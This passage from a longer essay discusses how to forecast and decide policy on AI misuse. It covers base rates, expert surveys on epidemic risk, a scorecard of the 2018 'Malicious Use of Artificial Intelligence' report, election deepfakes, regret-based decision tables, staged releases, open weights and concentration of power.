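Attacks don't always shift elsewhere, though. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. Crime shifted elsewhere in about a quarter of the comparisons, and the benefits spread about as often to places or crimes that the project hadn't covered. Attacks are most likely to shift when the attackers are determined and another target suits them equally well.

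### Hidden attackers and uneven harm

The English doctor Harold Shipman murdered patients for more than twenty years while almost everyone believed they had died naturally. After an inquiry identified his victims, police recorded 172 of the killings in 2002–03, about one in six of the homicides recorded in England and Wales that year. Without an explanation, the figures would have appeared to show a sudden rise in murder, though the killings had taken place years earlier.

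AI misuse can be hard to trace. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from an international panel of researchers, found no known source for 46% of the incidents it collected. A steady count of detected attacks can also hide a rise in the actual number. For example, if investigators detect 20% of attacks and find ten, there were about 50. If the number of attacks then doubles while the detection rate falls to 10%, they will still find ten.

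Shipman's case also shows how much harm one unusual person can do. Brundage and colleagues expected some of the most worrying attacks to come from individuals and small groups whose aims are far from typical. A survey of what most people want won't reveal much about these attackers.

The size of attacks is as uneven as the number of people behind them. Aaron Clauset and colleagues found in 2007 that deaths from terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, in which attacks become about 25 times rarer when the minimum death toll is raised tenfold. In such a pattern, the deadliest tenth of fatal attacks causes about half of all deaths. An average over a few years will usually be too low, because those years are unlikely to include one of the worst attacks.

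### What ten quiet years can show

Suppose ten years pass without an AI-enabled catastrophe. If the yearly risk is f and the years are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − f)^10. The highest risk that would still produce ten quiet years at least 5% of the time is

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Ten years without an incident are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a yearly risk as high as 26%, though this doesn't mean a risk that high is likely.

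| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The last two rows match the experts' estimates of epidemic risk with and without certain AI abilities. It would take about 200 years without an epidemic to rule out the higher estimate and about 1,000 to rule out the lower.

Forecasters can combine the record with what they believed beforehand, but the resulting estimate depends mostly on the earlier belief. After ten quiet years, a forecaster who began by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely would estimate the yearly risk at 8.3%. One who began at 0.3%, as firmly as if they had already seen about 330 quiet years, would estimate it at 0.29%.

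The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo clearly had the motive for a biological attack but lacked the skill, even though it had money and trained scientists. It tried to use both botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, but those attempts apparently killed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

If AI supplies that skill, the old record becomes much less useful. For example, if there were 50 quiet years before attackers had capable AI and two quiet years since, the first period would rule out a yearly risk above 5.8% under the old conditions, but the second would be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 78% under the new ones. Combining the two periods makes sense only if nothing important changed. When models improve every few months, no level of ability lasts long enough to build up a long record.

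One way to forecast malign use is to keep the parts of the historical record that AI doesn't affect and adjust the rest, as GovAI did when it estimated the risk from lone attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that such estimates still need expert judgement because the links between what a model can do and the resulting harm are too complex to calculate directly.

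The experts' judgement is hard to check too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that groups of experts disagree and that nobody has worked out how to calibrate their estimates against real outcomes. Some participants hoped that AI models could stand in for scarce experts. A model that closely reproduces the experts' answers would save time but also reproduce their mistakes.

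### Scoring the 2018 report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* offers a rare chance to check forecasts of misuse. It has 26 authors, including Amodei, and grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. It covers technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so February 2023, five years after publication, is a reasonable deadline for its forecasts.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes 19 kinds of misuse as plausible examples, not definitive forecasts, and warns that some might not be possible within five years. It gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. In the table, "late" means that the first clear public cases came after February 2023.

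| Kind of misuse | Result | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing and chatbots that win victims' trust | Late | A dating-app studio's 4,700 AI personas |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | Late | Criminals' first known AI-developed zero-day, in 2026 |
| Automated hacking that evades detection | Late | Spies' agents that rebuilt detected tools |
| Human-like traffic that overwhelms a website | Unclear | Hard to distinguish from ordinary bots |
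| Automation of criminals' routine work | Late | AI agents in data extortion, from 2025 |
| Use of data to choose profitable victims | Partly | AI sorts stolen data, but people usually pick the victims |
| Poisoning of other people's AI systems | Unclear | Many experiments, few confirmed attacks |
| Copying a closed model by questioning it | Late | Rivals that trained models on Claude's answers |
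| Terrorist use of commercial robots or driverless cars | No clear case | Terrorists' drones have mostly had human pilots |
| Expert weapons skills for novices | No clear case | Known weapons developers already had expertise |
| One person attacking with many autonomous drones | No clear case | None outside war |
| Coordinated swarms | Partly | Military use, and a freelance team's simulation |
| Attacks by machines out of contact with the attacker | Partly | Drones in Ukraine that can finish an attack alone |
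| Automated surveillance of dissent | On time | Facial recognition in China |
| Fake video or audio of leaders | On time | A fake surrender by Ukraine's president in 2022 |
| Personalised disinformation for swing voters | No clear case | Little sign that it works |
| Automated influence campaigns | Late | Many cases, mostly with little reach |
| Floods of false or distracting content | Partly | Thousands of fake articles, but few readers |
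| Manipulation of what platforms show people | Unclear | Outsiders rarely see how the algorithms work |

Of the 19 kinds of misuse predicted, two appeared when expected, six appeared late, four happened in part, four have no clear case, and three are impossible to judge. Even the two correct predictions deserve limited credit, because the authors noted that some of the examples were already happening on a small scale.

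"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) was more accurate about how AI would change attacks than about when. It predicted that cheaper labour would make more victims worth attacking, which is close to what Anthropic's investigators reported eight years later. It also suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language, and in 2026 Anthropic described an operator who recruited informants in Syria without knowing Arabic.

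Many of the digital attacks required good language models, and ChatGPT appeared only three months before the deadline. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, while people who worried about misuse expected most of it too early. Both errors are possible at once because criminals need time to adopt a new tool.

In a survey at a 2017 hacking conference, cited by Brundage and colleagues, 62% of the security professionals who responded expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, no case had been publicly documented by February 2018. One of the first widely reported AI frauds came in 2019, when criminals apparently cloned an executive's voice and took about €220,000 from a British energy company. But the 62% may have been right, since malware rarely reveals whether AI helped to write it.

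The largest omission from the 19 examples is AI helping someone make a biological weapon, which now dominates forecasts of catastrophic misuse. Face-swapped pornography appears in the paper mainly as a sign that people might stop trusting video. A year later, the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornographic, so pornography was already the main form of deepfake abuse.

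The warnings in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) may have prevented some of the attacks it predicted. The report proposed delaying risky publications and offering AI through a central service that could block misuse, and leading developers later did both. Nobody can tell how many attacks these measures prevented.

### Deepfakes and elections

In 2024, countries with about half the world's population held elections, and many commentators expected AI fakes to disrupt them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects their warnings, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Michigan Public (2024) quotes Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media, on the "nightmare situation" of a bombshell fake released within a day of the vote.

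IPIE counted 215 incidents involving AI content and found at least one in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. But Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, reports no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully changed any result that year. They were few compared with ordinary falsehoods, and the people who saw them often agreed with them already. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms, according to CIVICUS's *FUTURE-PROOFING ELECTIONS AGAINST DEEPFAKE DISINFORMATION*.

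The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found no intent to deceive in 39 of its 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a cloned one to speak to voters. The other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars each to make without AI. IPIE, by contrast, found that 69% of incidents had a harmful role, but that figure comes from how people described the incidents and doesn't measure changes in votes.

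The warnings were right that AI would increase the supply of fakes but wrong about their effect. AI makes a fake cheaper to produce, but it still has to reach voters and change their minds. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. If professional campaigns struggle to persuade voters, people using cheap fake videos probably will too. Both pairs of researchers had made this argument before 2024, so forecasters could have known it.

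Small effects could still have gone unnoticed. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million, and no study of deepfakes could detect a shift of that size. Romania's 2024 presidential election is harder to assess. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round that December, partly because of undisclosed use of AI and other digital technology, but the evidence that officials released was mainly about coordinated TikTok accounts and hidden campaign spending.

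The warnings also missed other harms. Stockwell describes sexual deepfakes of British women politicians, and a real candidate who received abuse because people thought AI had invented him. Fear of AI also caused some trouble. A Democratic consultant commissioned the year's best-known American fake, a phone call imitating President Biden's voice, and said he wanted to raise the alarm about AI.

The Munich Security Conference warned against complacency after 2024 because persuasive AI would keep improving. The American midterms of November 2026 were an early test of that warning. By October, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) had shown that AI advertising went well beyond a few isolated fakes, and *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) soon put the number of ads above 200. *LLMs Are Still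 Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most chatbots tested couldn't recognise AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves.

The advertisements nevertheless failed to sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. His victory alone is weak evidence that the deepfakes had no effect, since he might have won by more without them.

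### The epidemic-risk study

Of the 46 experts who estimated epidemic risk for Williams and colleagues, 78% held doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most thought the AI abilities in the study would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040. The ability measured by the virology test arrived earlier than they expected, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks a second ability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats, probably did too.

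Experts overestimated how well beginners with AI would do in a laboratory. Before the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters to predict them. The median virologist expected 40% of beginners with AI to complete the central tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. In the trial, 5.2% did. With such small groups, the gap between virologists and superforecasters may be partly due to chance.

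The same people disagreed widely about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. A quarter put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. After they learned the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute wrote in its summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but its detailed figures show that only 26 of the 65 who answered again did so, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs.

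The institute also asked how the risk would change if a later trial found that AI helped beginners much more:

| Beginners who succeed with AI | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold rise in beginners' success roughly doubles the estimated risk, whereas in the study by Williams and colleagues, certain AI abilities multiplied it by five. The two estimates assume different AI abilities, so a "two- to fivefold increase" is not the margin of error for a single forecast.

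The risk may rise more slowly than beginners' success because beginners cause only part of it. Suppose they account for a share n of the original risk, and everything else stays the same when their success rate quintuples. The total risk then grows by a factor of

$$1 + 4n$$

A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% implies n is about one third, and the 50% scenario gives nearly the same answer. The rest would come from people who already have the skills and from accidents. The survey counted laboratory leaks as human-caused, so only part of its 0.3% is a forecast of malign use.

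### What changes slowly

Misuse may be predictable because people's motives change much less than their tools. Thieves want money, spies want secrets and autocrats want to know who opposes them. Brundage and colleagues expected malicious use of AI to grow along with ordinary use, just as criminals had taken up electricity and computer networks. A forecaster in 2018 who predicted the same crimes with less human labour would have described most of Anthropic's 2026 cases fairly well.

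The profit motive also makes crime easier to predict. Criminals have little reason to abandon a profitable method until defenders make it too difficult, so last year's most common frauds are a good guide to next year's. Insurers and banks rely on this. But new technology can still create something new to steal, such as the keys to other people's AI accounts, which hackers now use to run attacks.

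Even extreme attacks may follow a rough pattern. In 2013, Clauset and Ryan Woodard estimated an 11 to 35% chance that at least one terrorist attack between 1968 and 2007 would be as deadly as that of 11 September 2001. An analyst could have usefully warned that such an attack was possible, without knowing who would carry it out or how. But the estimate assumes that the pattern behind past attacks stayed the same, and AI might change it.

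Misuse is most predictable when many people commit similar crimes for money and least predictable when one person with an unusual motive gains a new ability. A wrong forecast could lead to the most deaths in the second case.

### When a forecast helps the attacker

An attacker can learn from a detailed forecast of misuse which methods experts consider most promising. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

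According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, this danger led the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity to keep a question about biological risk out of the main tournament, where participants discussed their reasoning with one another. They asked about the risk from pathogens in a separate survey instead.

Secrecy makes forecasts harder to trust, because outsiders can't check the reasoning or find out later who was right. Forecasters can publish an overall probability and show the details only to people who can strengthen the defences. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of a secret forecast, which is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. If they release the forecast once the danger has passed, readers can recompute the code to check that nobody rewrote the text.

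## How should people decide when forecasts cannot be trusted?

Governments and AI developers have to set rules before anyone knows whose forecasts are right. They usually try to agree on a forecast and then choose the policy that suits it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that this tends to fail under deep uncertainty because people either can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or trust it too much and have no plan in case it is wrong.

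Robust decision-making starts with the policy instead. It looks for one that does tolerably well in many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The method grew partly out of arguments at RAND about computer models of war. In 1982, while a British fleet sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics there challenged the modellers to predict the fighting. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. In robust decision-making, analysts use models to find out how a plan could fail:

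1. They write down the proposed policies and the goals each should meet.
2. They run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. For AI misuse, these might differ in the number of attackers and the speed at which defenders repair software.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. They change the policy to deal with that weakness, or choose a sign that would warn them of it, and then test the policy again.

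Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that seeking predictions about problems like climate change can be counterproductive and even dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose a government must choose among three policies on AI misuse without knowing whether misuse will be small or large. The losses below are invented and include both the harm from attacks and the burden of the policy itself. Strict limits are less of a burden if misuse is large because some of the activity they prevent would have been harmful.

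| Policy | Loss if misuse is small | Loss if misuse is large | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Moderate safeguards | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Strict limits | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Regret is a policy's loss minus the smallest loss that any of the policies would have produced in the same future. If misuse is large, taking no action loses 100 and the best policy loses 20, so taking no action has a regret of 80. Moderate safeguards have the smallest maximum regret, even though they are not the best policy in either future.

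A government that looked only at the worst possible loss would choose strict limits, which never lose more than 30. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes this kind of rule as often too conservative. Regret also counts the losses from unnecessary caution, but it doesn't always favour a mild policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranked climate policies by maximum regret across 100 versions of the models that economists use, and the ranking favoured faster emissions cuts.

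Probabilities can still help. If p is the probability that misuse is large, the expected losses are:

- no action: 100p
- moderate safeguards: 10 + 30p
- strict limits: 30 − 10p

Moderate safeguards have the lowest expected loss when p is between about 14% and 50%. Two forecasters who put p at 20% and 45% disagree a great deal, but they should recommend the same policy, so a rough forecast is enough here.

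Other numbers can change the answer:

| Change to the example | Policy with the smallest maximum regret | Range of p where moderate safeguards are best |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate safeguards | 14–50% |
| Moderate safeguards work less well and lose 60 if misuse is large | Strict limits | 20–33% |
| Strict limits lose only 15 if misuse is small | Strict limits | 14–20% |
| No action loses 1,000 if misuse is large | Moderate safeguards | 1–50% |

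The last row shows why people who fear a huge catastrophe want action even when they think it unlikely. If those losses described a single year, a rough forecast would not be enough, because the experts' two estimates of epidemic risk, 0.3% and 1.5%, fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold.

A weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option nobody using it would choose can change which policy it recommends. Suppose someone adds a total ban to the original list, with a loss of 90 if misuse is small and zero if it is large. The ban's maximum regret is 90, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it lowers the best possible loss under large misuse from 20 to zero, which raises the maximum regret of moderate safeguards to 40. The maximum regret of strict limits stays at 30, so they become the recommended policy. Anyone who decides which options go on the list can therefore influence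 the result.

The list of futures matters too, since decision theory deals only with known unknowns, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes.

### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. American military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive by 2029 could similarly help officials consider what they would wish they had done by then.

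Some preparations, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, are worth making whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others should depend on what happens. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to AI capability and start helping displaced workers when there are signs of job losses. But governments need years to set up unemployment insurance and retraining, so they have to build those systems before workers need them. The advice also reflects RAND's focus on American interests. Sarma and colleagues recommend continuous support for AI research regardless of the forecasts, but someone who fears rapid progress would be unlikely to consider that policy robust.

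Planners should also decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume slow progress.

Whether a trigger has been met can depend on its wording, as the second one shows. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, reports that AI writes 80% of Anthropic's code. The company may already have passed the 50% mark if writing code counts as research, but it may not have if research mainly means choosing what to investigate.

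Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically by itself. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what crossing it means. But full discretion is also risky, because a company that would lose money by acting can find a reason to dismiss the sign. One compromise is a threshold that automatically triggers a review but not a particular response.

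Mengesha proposes a public registry to make such plans harder to ignore. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do if certain things happened. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would show where two plans conflict, or where everyone expects someone else to respond. The public authority running it could keep sensitive details private.

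Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay into a shared fund to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know how much they needed to pay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI companies face a similar problem if each doubts that the others will slow down. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals already allow for this by letting a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without those safeguards.

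### Early-warning signs

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) suggests a way to find early warnings of major changes in AI. Experts list milestones on the way to a major change, then draw arrows between them to show which ones make others possible. The milestones that many others depend on are the "canaries", named after the birds miners once took underground because they reacted to poisonous gas before people did.

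Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking experts about what they know first-hand. A machine-learning researcher can describe what today's methods can't do, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. Those organising the consultation can then turn each limitation into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone also want the public to help decide how to respond, since an early warning gives people time to discuss what they want.

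A canary can mislead if the experts have drawn the wrong arrows. AI's success on the virology test, for example, poorly predicted what beginners could do in a laboratory. AI could also reach a dangerous ability by a route that nobody drew. It's safer to watch several signs that depend on different assumptions.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Better warning signs can only partly solve a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. When chemists discovered in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer, refrigerators and aerosol cans around the world already contained them. Governments later phased them out, but scientists don't expect the ozone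 over Antarctica to recover until about 2066.

The argument over pausing AI has followed this pattern. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei considers that letter premature and compares studying the dangers of that time's models to learning human psychology from bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted a slowdown himself, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that efforts to prevent harm need time to keep up. But a slowdown is probably harder to arrange now that companies have invested much more money in AI.

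Slow institutions make the dilemma worse. If a law takes three years to pass, legislators have to begin three years before they need it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

The earlier example can show when waiting makes sense. Suppose large misuse has a 20% chance of occurring, and the choice is between no action and moderate safeguards. A warning sign appears in 80% of futures with large misuse and 20% of futures without it.

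| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never act | 20 |
| Introduce safeguards now | 16 |
| Wait for the sign, if safeguards still work as well by then | 12 |
| Wait for the sign, if late safeguards reduce the loss only from 100 to 80 | 18.4 |

Waiting is the best choice if the warning sign comes early enough, but if it comes too late, only never acting is worse. The cutoff is a loss of 65 with late safeguards. So the government needs to know how quickly it could act after a warning, which it can test with drills.

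Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse. If a government requires a licence and later finds the licence unnecessary, it can abolish the requirement. But such a mistake isn't always easy to correct. Companies may defend a rule that keeps out their competitors, and a start-up that closed because of the rule won't reopen when the rule is abolished.

### Is precaution mere speculation?

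Critics object that precaution has real downsides and guards against imaginary harms. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute collects several versions of this objection, which hold that predictions of disaster can support AI companies' marketing, distract people from the harm AI does today, and assume that a technology's design determines its effects on society. Scientific American reports similar doubts about Anthropic's warnings that AI may soon build better AI. Sceptics see the warnings as a business strategy, and one professor accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

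According to the essay, people can look for hazards without predicting the future as a whole. They can start with plausible extensions of today's AI, imagine them in today's institutions, and ask which features would make harm more likely. An engineer can notice that a building has only one exit without forecasting next year's fires. This method works less well for AI that would also change the institutions, because many of the analyst's assumptions would no longer hold.

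Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, asks how much proof a startling forecast needs. He cites an estimate based on how long and how hard people have tried to build human-level AI, and on almost nothing about how AI works. Using information up to 2021, it gives an 8% chance of success by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These figures are rough, with a range of 1 to 18% for 2036, but they suggest that the lack of human-level AI so far is a weak reason to assume it won't be built soon.

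People who demand proof before acting are therefore betting that it will arrive in time. But the argument for acting without proof can also go too far. Sarma and colleagues point out that a possible catastrophe can seem to justify almost any amount of spending on precaution, and that nobody can count the inventions that regulation prevented. In the original example, a 1% chance of large misuse would not justify moderate safeguards, because their expected loss would be 10.3, compared with 1 for no action.

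### Releasing a model in stages

Staged access lets a developer learn about a model before deciding whether to release it more widely. The developer might start with its own staff and outside testers, then add organisations that defend important software, and finally the public. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news. It published larger and larger versions over nine months and released the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

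Even if the first stage of a release passes without incident, serious misuse could still occur later. If one user in 100,000 would attempt serious harm, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 1% chance of including such a person, but a release to ten million people would reach about 100. Trusted testers are also less likely than strangers to want to do harm. The early stages are more useful for finding flaws in the model and giving defenders time to prepare before a wider release. Goldstein reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from release because it could find more than ten thousand software flaws.

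In November 2026 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of all new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that check requests and answers for harmful use. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

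This is a trigger-based policy. Release depends on how well the filters work, so Anthropic doesn't have to forecast how many people want to attack someone. If the filters improve quickly, the pause does little harm. But honest users, including people who defend computer networks, have to wait too, while criminals can keep using older models or turn to other companies. Anthropic also sets the standard and judges its own progress, under pressure from customers and investors.

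Amodei wants the law to take over part of that job. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he proposes blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. Government agencies or licensed organisations would carry out mandatory tests.

Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. This suggests investors didn't expect the measures to cost much, though a single day's share price can move for other reasons.

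Some critics think Anthropic should do far more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver has to stop because slowing to 50 isn't enough. But a slower car is safer if its driver would see the edge in time to brake, so people who trust early-warning signs have more reason to accept a slowdown than people who don't.

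Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without letting China win. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

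A pause by one company also gives its competitors a chance to catch up. Goldstein cites Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop together and check on one another, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need the option to gain time and asks the US government to support work on the necessary tools. Someone can support building those tools without believing that a pause is necessary now, because in many futures they would be worth having in case one is needed later.

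### Publishing a model's weights

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights. That is a strong reason to wait before publishing the weights of a model with a new and dangerous ability. A developer could first offer the model as a service for several months, watch how people misuse it, and give defenders time to prepare.

Publishing a model's weights adds little risk if attackers can already download an equally capable model elsewhere. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This approach left the government free to impose restrictions later, but it works only if officials notice the danger before someone publishes the model that creates it.

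Open weights also have benefits that a closed service can't fully provide. Researchers can examine the model without its developer's permission, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and no government or company can cut users off. Sarma and colleagues warn that barriers to open-source development can concentrate power among a few leading AI developers.

### Preparing to withstand attacks

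Any restriction on access will sometimes fail. If safeguards stop 99% of a thousand serious attempts, ten still get through. Resilience means limiting the damage from the attempts that succeed and recovering quickly. A hospital that keeps tested backups can restore its records after an attack, and a country with spare vaccine factories can respond sooner to an epidemic.

These investments are robust because they work against attackers who use open-weight models, stolen models or no AI at all. They also help with accidents and natural diseases, so they are useful even if AI misuse stays small. Suppose that adding better preparation to moderate safeguards cuts the loss from large misuse from 40 to 20, but adds 5 to the loss whether misuse is small or large. The total loss is then 15 if misuse is small and 25 if it is large. The maximum regret is 15, compared with 20 for moderate safeguards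 alone. The combined policy also has a lower expected loss than strict limits as long as the probability of large misuse is below 75%, compared with 50% for moderate safeguards alone.

Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in resilience because they would pay for it while everyone else shared the benefit. An AI developer gains little from a hospital's backups, and the hospital may have more urgent uses for its money. Governments can fund this work or require it, as they do with fire safety. But some losses are too severe to recover from, so resilience can't replace prevention. Mengesha accepts that prevention remains the better investment against threats to humanity's survival.

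### Who keeps the strongest models?

Restricting access hinders many criminals and terrorists, but it also leaves the most powerful AI with a few companies and governments, which could misuse it themselves. Goldstein describes reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. An American might see this as national defence, while someone in a country the agency targets would see a foreign state with a weapon that nobody else is allowed to have.

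The worked example can include this danger. Suppose strict limits add a 5% chance that a small group will use its control of AI to seize power, with a loss of 400. That adds 20 to the expected loss whether misuse by others is small or large:

$$0.05 \times 400 = 20$$

Strict limits then lose 50 or 40, so they are worse than moderate safeguards if misuse is small and no better if it is large. Nobody can reliably estimate that 5% added chance. But the calculation shows how large it would have to be to rule out strict limits, and it is easier to argue about whether the chance is that large than about its exact value.

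Publishing everything wouldn't distribute power equally either, because open weights prevent a monopoly on a model but not on the computing power to run it. A government with a million AI chips can run far more copies than a citizen with one computer. Reversibility favours keeping weights closed, but it can also count against restriction, because a group that has used its exclusive access to take power won't give that power back.

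Some safeguards involve less of a conflict than others. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons restricts what people can do with a model, but leaves almost everyone with almost all of its benefits. A rule that only approved organisations may use the model restricts who has power. Such filters are harder to apply to hacking, because defenders and attackers often need the same help, so someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

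Those decisions are less dangerous if no company or ministry makes them alone. Amodei wants third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR and two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators can reveal abuse, but someone else needs the authority to stop it. Legislators could also require several independent bodies to approve restrictions, let excluded users appeal to a court, and give each restriction an expiry date. A government that wanted to keep its exclusive access would then have to defend it in public each time a restriction expired.
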